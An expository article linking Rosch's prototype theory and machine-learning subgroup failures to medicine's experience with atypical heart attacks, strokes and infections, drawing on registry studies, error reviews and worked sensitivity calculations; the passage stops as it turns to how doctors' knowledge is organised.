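# AI failures on atypical members of familiar categories, and what medicine's experience teaches

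## What is an atypical presentation, and when is it a distribution shift?

In medicine, a *presentation* is the set of symptoms and signs an illness produces in a patient. An *atypical presentation* is a true case of a known illness that lacks the usual features or has unexpected ones. Suppose two people are having heart attacks. One has crushing chest pain. The other, like many patients in heart-attack registries, has no chest pain, only nausea and breathlessness. The two cases look different, but the correct label and the urgency are the same.

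An atypical presentation differs from a rare disease. The patient with nausea has a very common condition that is presenting in an unusual way, whereas a rare disease can present just as the textbook describes.

Machine-learning models have the same difficulty. A model here is a program that has learned from labelled examples to assign new cases to classes such as "heart attack" or "pedestrian". It can do well on a class as a whole and still miss the members that look unlike the rest. Researchers often attribute such failures to *distribution shift*, a difference between the data in training and the data in use, and call it "within-class shift" when the difference lies inside a single class. That description is sometimes right, but often the distribution has not changed. Distinguishing the two situations requires some psychology and a little probability.

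### Good and poor examples of a category

People see some members of a category as better examples of it than others. Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, spent much of the 1970s showing this for everyday categories. An older view held that a category contains only things with all its defining features, and that they all belong equally. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), Rosch gave 209 students lists of fifty to sixty members of ten common categories, including fruit, birds and furniture, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how well each member fitted their idea of the category. Her instructions used dogs as an example, explaining that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so. When Rosch split the students at random into two halves, the halves' average ratings agreed almost perfectly, with correlations of .97 or higher. She called the clearest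 examples of a category, those rated as fitting it best, prototypes.

A member of a category can be less typical than others and still fully belong to it. A sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*), but a penguin is still a bird. Likewise, the patient with nausea is still having a heart attack.

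Typical members of a category tend to share more attributes with its other members than atypical ones do. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) had 400 students list the attributes of 120 objects, twenty from each of six categories, and scored each object by how many other members of its category had the same attributes. The scores correlated strongly with ratings of typicality, with rank correlations between .84 and .94. Hardly any attribute held for all twenty members of a category. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle, train) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included skates, a wheelbarrow and an elevator, had two.

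People who heard about these results tended to insist that all members of a category must share many attributes, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis thought this was because the name of a category brings its best examples to mind, and those do have a lot in common. A textbook's list of heart attack symptoms could easily produce the same illusion.

Rosch and Mervis also found that the more typical an object was of one category, the less people thought of it as belonging to others. They studied everyday objects, but if the finding also holds for illnesses, an atypical heart attack is harder to recognise for two reasons. It lacks the features that heart attacks usually have, and the features it does have, nausea and breathlessness, suggest a stomach upset or a chest infection.

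Rosch herself later called talk of a prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction" in *Principles of Categorization* (1978). For most natural categories, people judge how typical each member is, but there is no single best member stored in the mind. People are faster to confirm that an item belongs to a category when it is typical, but typicality ratings don't show what process they use, and how neural networks represent typicality is a separate question.

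### What an average sensitivity hides

A class with several kinds of member is, in statistical terms, a mixture. Write y for the label, x for what the model receives (a list of symptoms, say, or an electrocardiogram), and g for a *subgroup*, meaning a set of cases within the class that share some feature, whether or not anyone has recorded it. Then

P(x | y) = Σ_g P(g | y) · P(x | g, y)

The left side gives the probability of each way a heart attack can look. The right side adds up the probabilities of that appearance within each subgroup, P(x | g, y), weighted by the subgroup's share of all heart attacks, P(g | y).

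*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a model detects. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. Once training is over, a model of this kind is a fixed rule, so there is some set of inputs that it flags as heart attacks, and its sensitivity is the probability that a true heart attack falls in that set. Adding up both sides of the formula over the set gives

sensitivity = Σ_g P(g | y) · sensitivity_g

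which is to say that the sensitivity for the class is the weighted mean of the sensitivities for its subgroups.

Suppose a model detects 95% of typical heart attacks and 50% of atypical ones. In a hospital where 10% of heart attacks are atypical, its sensitivity is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. If the same model is moved to a hospital where 40% are atypical, its sensitivity falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. It still detects each kind of heart attack at the same rate, but it now misses 230 of every 1,000 heart attacks instead of 95.

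Of the 95 misses in the first hospital, 50 come from the 100 atypical patients and 45 from the 900 typical ones. Most people would call the hospital's overall figure good, but a tenth of the patients account for more than half of the errors.

We also can't work out a model's detection rates for typical and atypical cases from its average alone. A different model that detects 92% of typical cases and 77% of atypical ones also scores 90.5% in the first hospital. In the second hospital it scores 86%, nine points better than the first model. A buyer who had only the first hospital's overall figures couldn't tell which model would do better in the second.

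This is why researchers report *worst-group accuracy* next to the average. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's accuracy on the group where that accuracy is lowest. For the two groups of heart attacks alone, it is 50% for one model and 77% for the other, whatever the mix of patients. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a less strict measure for its theory, *adjusted accuracy*, which gives every subgroup equal weight. By this measure, the two models score 72.5% and 84.5%. Both measures require someone to have defined the subgroups and recorded which patients belong to each. If nobody has, a good class average can hide poor accuracy on a subgroup, a problem called *hidden stratification*.

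Specificity does not enter the calculation, since it concerns only people who are not having a heart attack. But the crudest remedy, flagging everyone with nausea, would catch more of the atypical cases and lower specificity, because the model would also flag many people with food poisoning.

### Three situations under one phrase

The move from one hospital to the other changed only the proportions P(g | y). This fits the definition of subpopulation shift in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026), in which training and test data contain the same subgroups, each with the same internal distribution, in different proportions. In this literature, a "subgroup" is often a combination of a label and some other attribute, so a subpopulation shift may also include a change in how common the class is.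 Pan and colleagues separate the two kinds of change in their notation. The parameter β is the frequency of the positive class, while a within-class shift is a change in the α parameters, which describe how often an attribute goes along with the label inside each class.

The changed mix did harm because the model was less accurate on atypical cases even before the move. If p is the atypical share, the model's sensitivity in percent is 95 − 45p, where 45 is the *performance gap*, the accuracy on typical cases minus the accuracy on atypical ones. If the gap were zero, the new hospital's mix of patients would not have mattered.

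The problem is harder when a subgroup was absent from the training data. Formally, this is still a change of proportions, from zero to something, but the training data hold no direct evidence of what those members look like, and nobody can measure the model's sensitivity to them in advance. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) studied this situation in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* by training image classifiers to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes, then testing them on subtypes held back from training. Their toy example is a model that learns "vehicle" from airplanes and automobiles and then has to classify a ship.

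On most of Su and colleagues' data sets, accuracy on the broad category fell by 29 to 40 points when the models were shown new subtypes. It fell by only 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist, where the training data sampled each category much more densely (3,427 species across 25 orders). The models' confidence, however, fell by only 2 to 16 points. On one data set, the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, while its average confidence fell from 93.4% to 82.3%. Su and colleagues then applied a standard set of corruptions to ordinary images until accuracy had dropped by the same amount. The corrupted images lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for clear images of new subtypes. Su and colleagues trained these networks from scratch. Starting from a pretrained network reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

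A model can also fail on atypical patients without any distribution shift. In this case, a tenth of patients are atypical both in the training data and at the hospital that uses the model. Sensitivity is 90.5% both in the test and on the ward, and the model misses half of the atypical patients in both places. A monitoring system that compares new data with old would not detect this failure, which comes from how the model was trained. Standard training minimises the average error, and as Wang and colleagues point out, rare groups contribute little to that average. A model can therefore do badly on them without raising the average error much, particularly if it relies on a *shortcut* that works for the majority. A shortcut is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label true.

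Kim and colleagues ran a simulation with two large groups and two small ones. When the large groups made up 90% of the training data, TabPFN, a model for data in tables, reached a mean accuracy of about 66% across the four groups and about 31% on the worst one. The test data held all four groups in equal numbers, so the mix did change between training and testing, but the worst-group accuracy would have been the same under any test mix.

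Strictly, a distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use. That includes a change in the mix of cases or a subgroup missing from training, but not a standing weakness on a minority that was in the training data. Such a weakness may well be the most common of the three, since it requires only a minority and a training method that averages, though this is inferred from how training works and not from a count of actual failures. Where someone has labelled the subgroups, a fairly direct way to identify it is to check the model's results on the atypical cases in the original test set. If the model already missed half of them, the weakness was there before the model was used at a new hospital.

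### Changes of other kinds

A disease can also become more or less common while its cases look the same, so that P(y) changes but P(x | y) doesn't. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats "label shift", "prevalence shift" and "prior probability shift" as names for this. Sensitivity doesn't change, because it is the proportion of people with the disease whom the model detects, but the share of alarms that are real does. If the model from the first hospital has a specificity of 90%, about half of its alarms are real when one patient in ten is having a heart attack, but only about one in twelve is real when one patient in a hundred is. Screening programmes face this problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on computer-aided detection of early neoplasia in Barrett's oesophagus, identifies recalibration,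 the decision rule and performance assessment as the stages where a change in prevalence needs most care.

If patients arrive with a disease for which the model has no label, they form a new class, and every answer the model can give is wrong. A new subgroup belongs to a class the model already has, so the right answer is among its labels. Su and colleagues use this difference to distinguish their subtypes from the usual problem of detecting foreign inputs. The term "label shift" is used inconsistently here. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates it with the arrival of a new class, whereas elsewhere it means only that the old classes have changed in frequency.

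The meaning of a label can also change, so that the same image needs a different label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* gives the example of certain patchy shadows on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but might label COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020.

The formulas don't quite separate these cases. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls a difference in P(x | y) between two settings "conditional shift", and gives the example of a tumour whose appearance varies across scanners or demographic groups. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* uses the same inequality, for diseases that cause the features in the image, as one definition of "concept shift", a term that also covers the relabelled pneumonia. Both names make some sense. If doctors move a group of patients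 out of "bacterial pneumonia", the images that remain under that label look different on average, just as they would if the disease itself had started to show differently. We can't tell from the numbers alone which of the two has happened.

The idea of an atypical presentation depends on where the labels came from. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) distinguishes data sets in which the label is a cause of the image from those in which it is an effect. When a biopsy has confirmed melanoma, the disease causes the skin's appearance, and editing the photograph would not change the laboratory's finding. When a doctor labels the same skin "suspicious" by looking at it, the appearance determines the label. An atypical presentation makes proper sense only with the biopsy label, because a patient can then have the disease without its usual appearance. The paper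 also classifies shifts by their causes. *RadEdit* (2023) draws on this scheme to separate *manifestation shift*, a change in how the disease physically shows itself in the body, from *acquisition shift*, a change of scanner or imaging protocol. Both alter P(x | y), but only manifestation shift relates to the patients' illness.

### Typical of what?

A "typical" heart attack might be the most common kind, the kind described in textbooks, or the kind closest to the average of some data set. The same patients often fit all three descriptions, but a patient can fit one and not the others.

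If an illness has five classic signs, and each appears in 80% of cases independently of the others, only 33% of patients have all five (0.8⁵). Most patients may therefore not match the full textbook description, even when every sign in it is common. Real symptoms are not independent, so the actual figure for any illness will differ, but the full set can never be more frequent than its rarest sign and is usually a good deal less frequent. Psychologists know of a related effect: for some categories, what counts as a good example depends on an ideal, even when hardly any member meets it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories* gives the example of foods to eat on a diet, where the ideal is zero calories.

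Typicality as closeness to an average is easier to define and better suited to computers. Wang and colleagues compute a prototype for each class by averaging the model's internal representations of that class's training examples, then measure how much closer a case lies to its own class's prototype than to the rival one. Such an average depends on which cases are in the data. Castro and colleagues note that patients have a biopsy only if their skin has already raised suspicion, so a data set with biopsy labels does not represent pigmented skin lesions in general. It presumably underrepresents harmless-looking melanomas the most. Similarly, a heart-attack data set made up of people recruited because they had chest pain would contain no painless cases, and its average patient would closely match the textbook description.

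An average can also fail to match any individual patient. If half of the patients rate their pain at ten and half at zero, the mean is five, even though no patient gave that rating.

Doctors generally call a presentation atypical when it departs from the textbook, even if they see it every week. In the hospital where four heart attacks in ten are "atypical", the word does not mean rare. The weights in the mixture formula, however, measure only frequency. A team that chose its atypical test cases by their distance from a data-set average could easily collect the odd camera angles and blurred scans and leave out the patient with nausea.

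## What happens to patients whose illness does not look typical, and who are they?

The best evidence on atypical presentations concerns heart attacks, because large hospital registries have recorded whether each patient had chest pain. Canto, Shlipak and colleagues (2000), in *Prevalence, clinical characteristics, and mortality among patients with myocardial infarction*, studied 434,877 people with confirmed heart attacks at 1,674 American hospitals between 1994 and 1998. A third of them (142,445) had no chest pain when they reached hospital. The study defined chest pain broadly, to include pressure or discomfort in the chest and pain in the arm, neck or jaw, as Abbuhl notes in the commentary *Myocardial Infarction Without Chest Pain*.

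The two groups of patients differed in who they were, in how hospitals treated them and in how many died:

| | No chest pain | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 74.2 years | 66.9 years |
| Women | 49.0% | 38.0% |
| Diabetes | 32.6% | 25.4% |
| Earlier heart failure | 26.4% | 12.3% |
| Mean delay before reaching hospital | 7.9 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Confirmed diagnosis at admission | 22.2% | 50.3% |
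| Clot-dissolving drug or emergency angioplasty | 25.3% | 74.0% |
| Aspirin | 60.4% | 84.5% |
| Beta-blockers | 28.0% | 48.0% |
| Heparin | 53.4% | 83.2% |
| Died in hospital | 23.3% | 9.3% |

By these figures, patients without chest pain made up a third of the registry and about 55% of its deaths. The widest gap in treatment was in reopening the blocked artery with a drug or a balloon (angioplasty). Three quarters of the patients with chest pain had this done, compared with a quarter of those without it.

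### Age, sex and diabetes

The table gives the make-up of each group, from which we can calculate how often each kind of patient had no chest pain. About 39% of women had none, compared with 29% of men, as did 38% of people with diabetes, compared with 31% of people without it. The difference was largest for earlier heart failure, with no chest pain in about 51% of patients who had it and 29% of the rest.

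Diabetes is a weaker marker of painless heart attacks than its reputation suggests. Abbuhl remarked that doctors commonly learned to see it as the chief risk factor, yet two thirds of the patients without chest pain did not have diabetes, half were men, and three quarters had no history of heart failure. Diabetes still matters somewhat. In *Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients*, a single-hospital study, it independently predicted the absence of chest discomfort, as did female sex, anaemia and atrial arrhythmia. In *Clinical Impact of Atypical Chest Pain and Diabetes Mellitus*, a Korean registry study, patients with atypical chest pain died more often whether or not they had diabetes.

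The difference between the sexes depends heavily on age. Canto, Rogers and colleagues (2012), in *Association of age and sex with myocardial infarction symptom presentation*, analyzed data from the American registry for 1,143,513 patients from 1994 to 2006. Overall, 35.4% had no chest pain (42.0% of the women and 30.7% of the men). But the women were on average 73.9 years old and the men 66.5, and older people of both sexes have chest pain less often.

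Differences in age and other factors explain much of the raw gap between women and men in how often they have no chest pain. The gap can be measured with an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so 1 means no difference. The raw percentages give women an odds ratio of 1.63 for having no chest pain. When Canto and colleagues compared women with men in the same age band and adjusted for other differences, the ratio was 1.30 below the age of 45, 1.24 between 55 and 64, 1.13 between 65 and 74, and 1.03 from 75 upwards.

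Deaths followed a similar pattern. In hospital, 14.6% of the women and 10.3% of the men died. Among patients without chest pain, the odds of dying were 1.18 times as high for women under 45 as for men of the same age (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.39), so the true difference could be close to zero. From age 75, women had lower odds of dying than men, with an odds ratio of 0.81. According to I.M. Matters' report *Different MI presentations between the sexes diminish with age, observational study finds*, the researchers thought that heart attacks in younger women might partly have different causes, such as an artery spasm, or an eroded deposit instead of the ruptured one an older patient would have. If so, some atypical patients have an unusual form of the disease as well as unusual symptoms.

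### Did late recognition cause the deaths?

In the first table, patients without pain were less likely to be diagnosed and treated, and more likely to die. But they were also older and sicker to begin with, which makes death more likely after any heart attack, so the table alone does not show that missed diagnosis and treatment caused the extra deaths. The raw figures give an odds ratio for death of about 3.0. Canto and colleagues still found an odds ratio of 2.21 after adjustment, which according to Abbuhl covered age, other illnesses and the severity of the attack. The patients' poorer health therefore explains some of the excess deaths but leaves many unexplained.

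Less treatment doesn't explain most of the remainder either. Abbuhl reports that lower use of early standard treatments could explain only 28% of the higher mortality. That estimate leaves out harm done before patients arrived, and those without chest pain arrived an average of 2.6 hours later than those with it. In the single-hospital study, patients without chest discomfort also did worse, apparently in part because they waited longer after diagnosis for an invasive procedure.

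Møller, Rytgaard and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration*, tried to estimate what faster help would have achieved. They studied 5,418 calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and medical helpline about people who were diagnosed in hospital with a heart attack within 24 hours. Call-takers recorded chest pain as the main symptom in 76% of the calls and something else in the other 24%. An emergency ambulance went to 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. Within 30 days, 3% of the first group and 11% of the second had died.

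No trial has randomly assigned ambulances to such patients, so Møller and colleagues modelled the effect. They used age, sex, other illnesses, education and which phone number the patient had called to estimate each patient's chance of dying, and then calculated how many would have died if every patient without chest pain had got an emergency ambulance. The share who died would have risen by an estimated 2.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.7 to 4.8, which is compatible with no effect.

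Møller and colleagues point out that call-takers probably sent emergency ambulances to the people who sounded worst, and the records do not show how severe each heart attack was at the time of the call. This result therefore does not show that ambulances are useless. Ambulances also saved little time in Copenhagen. Patients without chest pain took a median of 51.5 minutes from call to hospital with an emergency ambulance and 61.6 minutes without one, a small difference compared with the hours that American patients lost before they reached hospital.

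Aspirin looked more promising. Of the patients who travelled by emergency ambulance and could safely take it, 73% with chest pain received it on the way, compared with 37% of those without. The model estimated that if all of the second group had received it, their 30-day mortality would have fallen from 12.8% to 7.4%, which is still more than twice the mortality of the ambulance patients who had chest pain. The researchers thought this effect too large. Most of these patients had the kinds of heart attack for which there is little evidence on early aspirin, and distances to hospital are short. The apparent benefit may also come largely from recognising the heart attack, since a crew that gives aspirin already suspects one and has probably recorded an electrocardiogram and perhaps called a cardiologist. Over a year, the model showed no significant reduction in a combined measure of deaths,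 new heart attacks and admissions for heart failure.

Acting on atypical symptoms by telephone can harm patients, because nobody on the call knows who is having a heart attack. The two Copenhagen lines took about 1.6 million calls from identifiable patients aged 30 or over in the period. Of these, 6,673, or roughly one in 240, concerned someone who was in hospital with a heart attack within a day. Giving aspirin to everyone with nausea or breathlessness would cause bleeding in some people whose hearts were fine. The study included only people with confirmed heart attacks, so it could not measure that harm.

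Late recognition probably kills some patients with atypical heart attacks, but the data do not show that it explains the whole difference in deaths.

### How many heart attacks are really painless?

Several later studies found far fewer painless cases than the best-known figure, the American one third. In *Presenting Symptoms in Men and Women Diagnosed With Myocardial Infarction* (Ferry, Anand and colleagues, 2019), research nurses interviewed 1,941 people in an Edinburgh emergency department before learning the results of the blood test for heart damage. Among the 274 who had the standard kind of heart attack, caused by disease in the artery itself, 93% of both women and men had chest pain.

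Wolfermann, Schmitz and colleagues (2025), in *Frequencies and trends of myocardial infarction symptoms*, found typical chest pain in 83.5% of heart attack patients in the Augsburg registry in Germany between 1985 and 1995, and in 80.0% between 2006 and 2019. A review by Rizk and Blankstein (2021), *Not All Heart Attacks are Created Equal*, reports that chest pain was the most common symptom among American heart attack patients under 50, occurring in 90% of men and 88% of women. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), the current international standard, describes the sensitivity of chest pain as high and similar in both sexes.

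The gap affects estimates of how well a diagnostic rule will perform. A model like the first one in the previous section, which misses half of atypical heart attacks, would have an overall sensitivity of about 92% if 7% of patients have no chest pain, and about 80% if 33% have none.

Part of the gap comes from how each study recorded symptoms. The Edinburgh nurses asked every patient and could enter several symptoms, while the Copenhagen call-takers could choose only one, so a caller with chest pain and worse breathlessness might be recorded under "breathing problems". *Gender Disparities in the Presentation, Management and Outcomes of Acute Coronary Syndrome* describes a registry from the Gulf states that also recorded one predominant symptom. In that registry, 86.3% of men and 76.1% of women had heart-type chest pain, and breathlessness was the main symptom in 5.6% of men and 12.3% of women.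 Some of the women recorded with breathlessness may have had chest pain too.

Ferry and colleagues criticise the largest studies for relying on clinical records collected afterwards. A doctor who suspects a heart attack will ask about chest pain and note the answer. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may do neither, and the patient is then counted as having no chest pain. A missed diagnosis can therefore produce an "atypical" record, although people usually assume that the atypical symptoms led to the missed diagnosis.

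Records can also omit symptoms. *Identification of Gender Differences in Acute Myocardial Infarction Presentation and Management* covers 5,358 discharge summaries from a hospital in Pakistan. Researchers found no heart-attack symptoms in 2,019 of them. Some of those patients had come from other hospitals, and some were critically ill on arrival. In the other 3,339 summaries, the researchers found chest pain recorded for only 56% of women and 69% of men.

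Patients too ill to describe their symptoms could distort the death rate as well. Suppose that 12 of 100 patients who truly have no chest pain die, as do 25 of another 50 who arrive unable to speak. If a registry records all 150 as having no chest pain, their death rate is about 25%, double the rate among the truly painless. Adjusting for severity removes some of this error but probably not all.

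Patient selection accounts for more of the gap, and the newer studies have their own weaknesses here. The Edinburgh team recruited only people for whom a doctor had already ordered the blood test on suspicion of a heart problem, so a patient whose nausea never made anyone think of the heart could not take part. They also left out anyone unable to consent and anyone with the most obvious type of heart attack on an electrocardiogram. The Augsburg analysis stopped at age 74, roughly the average age of the painless patients in the American registry, and patients who died in the first few days were never interviewed. The Copenhagen study left out nursing-home residents and people who were unconscious. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the 2012 paper says the American registry analysis started with 2,160,671 patients, so it excluded nearly half, because they had come from another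 hospital, had the heart attack as a secondary diagnosis or lacked data on age, sex or symptoms.

The criteria for diagnosing a heart attack have also changed. Ferry and colleagues used a sensitive blood test with a lower threshold for women than for men. Under the older test, which had a single threshold, 27 of their 90 women with heart attacks would not have been diagnosed, compared with 9 of the 184 men. Of those 27 women, 20 had typical pain, about the same proportion as among the women overall, so the new test did not mainly add women with atypical symptoms.

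Probably 80 to 90% of people under 75 who can describe their symptoms have chest pain. The proportion is likely lower among the old and the very ill, but it is hard to say how much lower, because the studies with the most careful interviews included the fewest such patients.

The word "atypical" is also confusing because it can include patients who have chest pain. Ferry and colleagues classed pain as typical only if it was in the chest, arm or jaw and the patient described it as dull, heavy, tight, crushing or something similar. Burning or stabbing pain counted as atypical. Among the men with heart attacks, 41% were atypical by that definition, but only 7% had no chest pain. The women were typical more often than the men (77% against 59%).

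Women report more symptoms besides chest pain. In *Symptoms of Infarction in Women*, a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 10,730 patients, women with suspected heart attacks were 1.4 times as likely as men to have nausea and vomiting and 1.67 times as likely to have palpitations. VIRGO, an American study based on interviews with nearly 3,000 younger patients in hospital, found that chest pain was the main symptom in both sexes but that women more often had a range of other symptoms with it. Clinicians were less likely to diagnose the women's symptoms as heart disease, according to Relias Media's *AMI in Young Women Usually Presents With Chest Pain, Other Symptoms* (2018). The women were also more likely to blame anxiety or stress, according to Varghese and Wenger's *Non-ST elevation acute coronary syndrome in women and the elderly* (2018). So a patient may have the textbook symptom and still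 be harder to diagnose, because her other symptoms suggest a different illness.

### Four kinds of feature

Heart-attack research mostly divides patients by a single symptom. Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to divide them that would work across diseases. Their review, *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, covered 56 papers that linked atypical presentations to diagnoses that were wrong, late, missed or never explained to the patient. Of these papers, 30 according to the abstract, or 34 according to the results section, defined an atypical presentation or gave a way to measure one. By either count, many gave no definition, and the definitions in the others often differed, even for the same disease.

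From these definitions Harada and colleagues derived four kinds of feature that a patient may have:

- *Primary* features are the classic ones that textbooks always list, such as chest pain in a heart attack.
- *Suggestive* features are not classic but still bring the disease to a doctor's mind. Shock together with sudden fluid in the lungs makes doctors think of a heart attack.
- *Uncommon* features belong to the disease but appear in few patients, as fatigue, dizziness and poor balance do in multiple sclerosis.
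- *Chameleon* features are classic signs of some other disease. A sudden change in mental state is one when the real cause is a stroke.

Each kind may be present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. Harada and colleagues identified four of these as having a high risk of error, all of which lack a primary feature.

| Features present | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestive only | A heart attack that shows itself only as sudden fluid in the lungs | 5 |
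| Suggestive and uncommon | Lung cancer that causes new neurological symptoms in a patient already known to have chronic lung disease | 15 |
| Uncommon only | A heart attack felt only as discomfort in the throat | 8 |
| Uncommon and chameleon | A stroke with only psychiatric symptoms | 1 |

The remaining five of the 34 papers relied on someone's judgement of how typical each case was.

The scheme is useful because it separates missing features from misleading ones, while the word "atypical" covers both. Throat discomfort alone gives the doctor little to go on, but a patient with only psychiatric symptoms is sent to the wrong specialist.

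The four patterns are less well supported than the four features. The table counts papers, not patients, and Harada and colleagues did not calculate an error rate for each pattern and say the patterns still need validation. The fourth pattern is based on a single review of strokes. The younger women in VIRGO who had chest pain and many other symptoms fit none of the four patterns because they had the primary feature, yet clinicians were less likely to recognise their heart disease.

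Whether a symptom counts as atypical can also change over time. In the plan for their review, Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2024), *Definitions and Measurements for Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors*, give the example of loss of taste, which doctors regarded as an atypical symptom of COVID-19 early in the pandemic but not later. The review therefore measures atypicality by how far the patient differs from the doctor's own picture of the disease, so the same patient can be typical to one doctor and atypical to another.

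### Strokes and infections

Stroke is the best-studied disease in the review after heart attack, and it shows a similar pattern. Brandler's 2015 study of 72,984 patients found that ambulance crews were more likely to miss strokes with atypical presentations. In Lever's 2013 study of 189 patients, 79.3% of those whose stroke went unrecognised had non-traditional symptoms. In Liberman's 2020 study of 478 patients, the figure was 35.7%, but it counted only error cases in which all the symptoms were non-traditional.

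Lever's figure is the probability that a missed stroke was atypical, P(atypical | missed). A patient would rather know the probability that a doctor will miss an atypical stroke, P(missed | atypical), which none of these percentages gives. Calculating it from Lever's figure requires knowing how common atypical strokes are and how many strokes doctors miss in total.

An experiment can measure the second probability directly. Liberman's group ran one in 2025 with 27 participants. Harada and colleagues report that 35% of the physicians misdiagnosed an atypical stroke case and none misdiagnosed a typical one. The experiment was very small, and "atypical" meant a stroke with mild symptoms rather than strange ones. But the researchers had decided which case was atypical before any physician saw it, and no difference in the patients' age or general health could explain the result.

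A urinary infection in an old person is harder to confirm than a clot in a coronary artery. Komagamine's 2022 study of 285 patients in Japan, with a median age of 82, counted a urinary infection as atypical if it caused no new urinary symptoms or signs. Doctors were less likely to diagnose these infections correctly. But old people often carry bacteria in their urine without being ill, so when urinary symptoms are missing, it is harder to know whether an infection is causing the illness.

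Age also seems to matter across diseases. In Middleton's 1989 study of 142 patients, atypical presentations caused 17% of the diagnostic errors in patients over about 65 and 10% of those in younger patients.

### How studies of errors can mislead

Of the 56 papers in the review, 31 found an association between errors and atypical presentations, and nine found that atypical patients waited longer for a diagnosis. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Harada and colleagues included only papers that discussed the connection and excluded 163 that did not investigate it.

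Many of the studies also begin with errors and look back at the patients, so they will contain many atypical cases even when such cases are rare on the ward. In the first hospital of the previous section, atypical cases made up a tenth of heart attacks but more than half of the missed ones. Published case reports probably exaggerate this further, because doctors tend to write up unusual cases. In an earlier review of 563 case reports of diagnostic errors, Harada's group classed 39.8% as atypical, which is not an estimate of the share of atypical patients in an ordinary clinic.

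Comparing errors with correct diagnoses solves this problem. Watanabe's 2025 study of 321 patients in Japan found atypical presentations in 64.1% of the cases with an error and 29.4% of those without. These figures give patients with atypical presentations about 4.3 times the odds of an error, since an odds ratio is the same whether it is calculated from the errors or from the presentations.

Yet this comparison depends on accurate labels, and in Watanabe's study the case reviewers judged which cases were atypical. A reviewer who knows that the diagnosis was missed has a reason to look for something odd about the patient, and most patients have something odd about them. Suppose atypical presentations had no effect on errors, so that 29.4% of both groups were truly atypical. If hindsight then led reviewers to call half of the remaining missed cases atypical, the share of missed cases labeled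 atypical would rise to 64.7%, almost exactly what the study found. Half would be a lot, and there is no evidence that the reviewers did this, but the numbers alone are not enough to rule it out.

Márk's 1994 study of 97 heart-attack patients in Hungary guarded against hindsight by using a rule fixed in advance to classify cases as atypical. A case was atypical if the patient had weakness, breathlessness or certain other symptoms without chest pain. Half of the misdiagnosed patients had atypical presentations, compared with 15% of the others, an odds ratio of about 5.7. That is good reason to think the connection between atypical symptoms and misdiagnosis is real, although a doctor who missed the heart attack may also have failed to record chest pain.

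Another safeguard is to ask doctors how typical a case looks before anyone knows how it will turn out. Hautz did this in 2019 with 755 patients in Switzerland, and an atypical rating was a good predictor that the diagnosis would later change. But the doctors were rating how well the patient fitted the diagnosis they had just made. If they had mistaken a heart attack for gastritis, the patient might well have looked like an odd case of gastritis. An atypical rating is a useful warning that the diagnosis may be wrong, but it doesn't show that the patient's real disease presented atypically.

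There is also an error in the opposite direction, because a registry of confirmed heart attacks contains only patients whose heart attack somebody eventually recognised. Zarling's 1983 study of 100 patients included some whose heart attack had not been diagnosed before they died. Patients without the classic pain were significantly less likely to have been diagnosed while alive. Someone who had a painless heart attack, went home with a diagnosis of indigestion and recovered would appear in neither kind of study.

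## How did medicine change its teaching and its rules, and did it help?

Medicine has responded to missed atypical cases by changing its teaching and vocabulary to help doctors recognise them, and by introducing tests that can detect a heart attack even when the symptoms are misleading. The evidence for the tests is much stronger, but most of it comes from patients whom a doctor already suspected of having a heart attack.

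### What doctors know about a disease

In the 1970s Arthur Elstein and colleagues watched 24 experienced physicians work through diagnostic problems, expecting the best of them to reason differently from the rest. As Bordage (1982) recounts in *The Cognitive Structure of Medical Knowledge*, the physicians all used much the same method. They thought of a few possible diagnoses very early and then tested them. The better physicians differed in what they knew and how they had organised it in memory.

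A 1982 study, described in *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1996), found that doctors almost always settled on the right diagnosis if it was among their first ideas, and missed it about six times in seven if it wasn't. So a doctor is likely to miss an atypical heart attack unless it quickly brings heart attacks to mind. Psychologists have three main theories of how a patient reminds a doctor of a disease.

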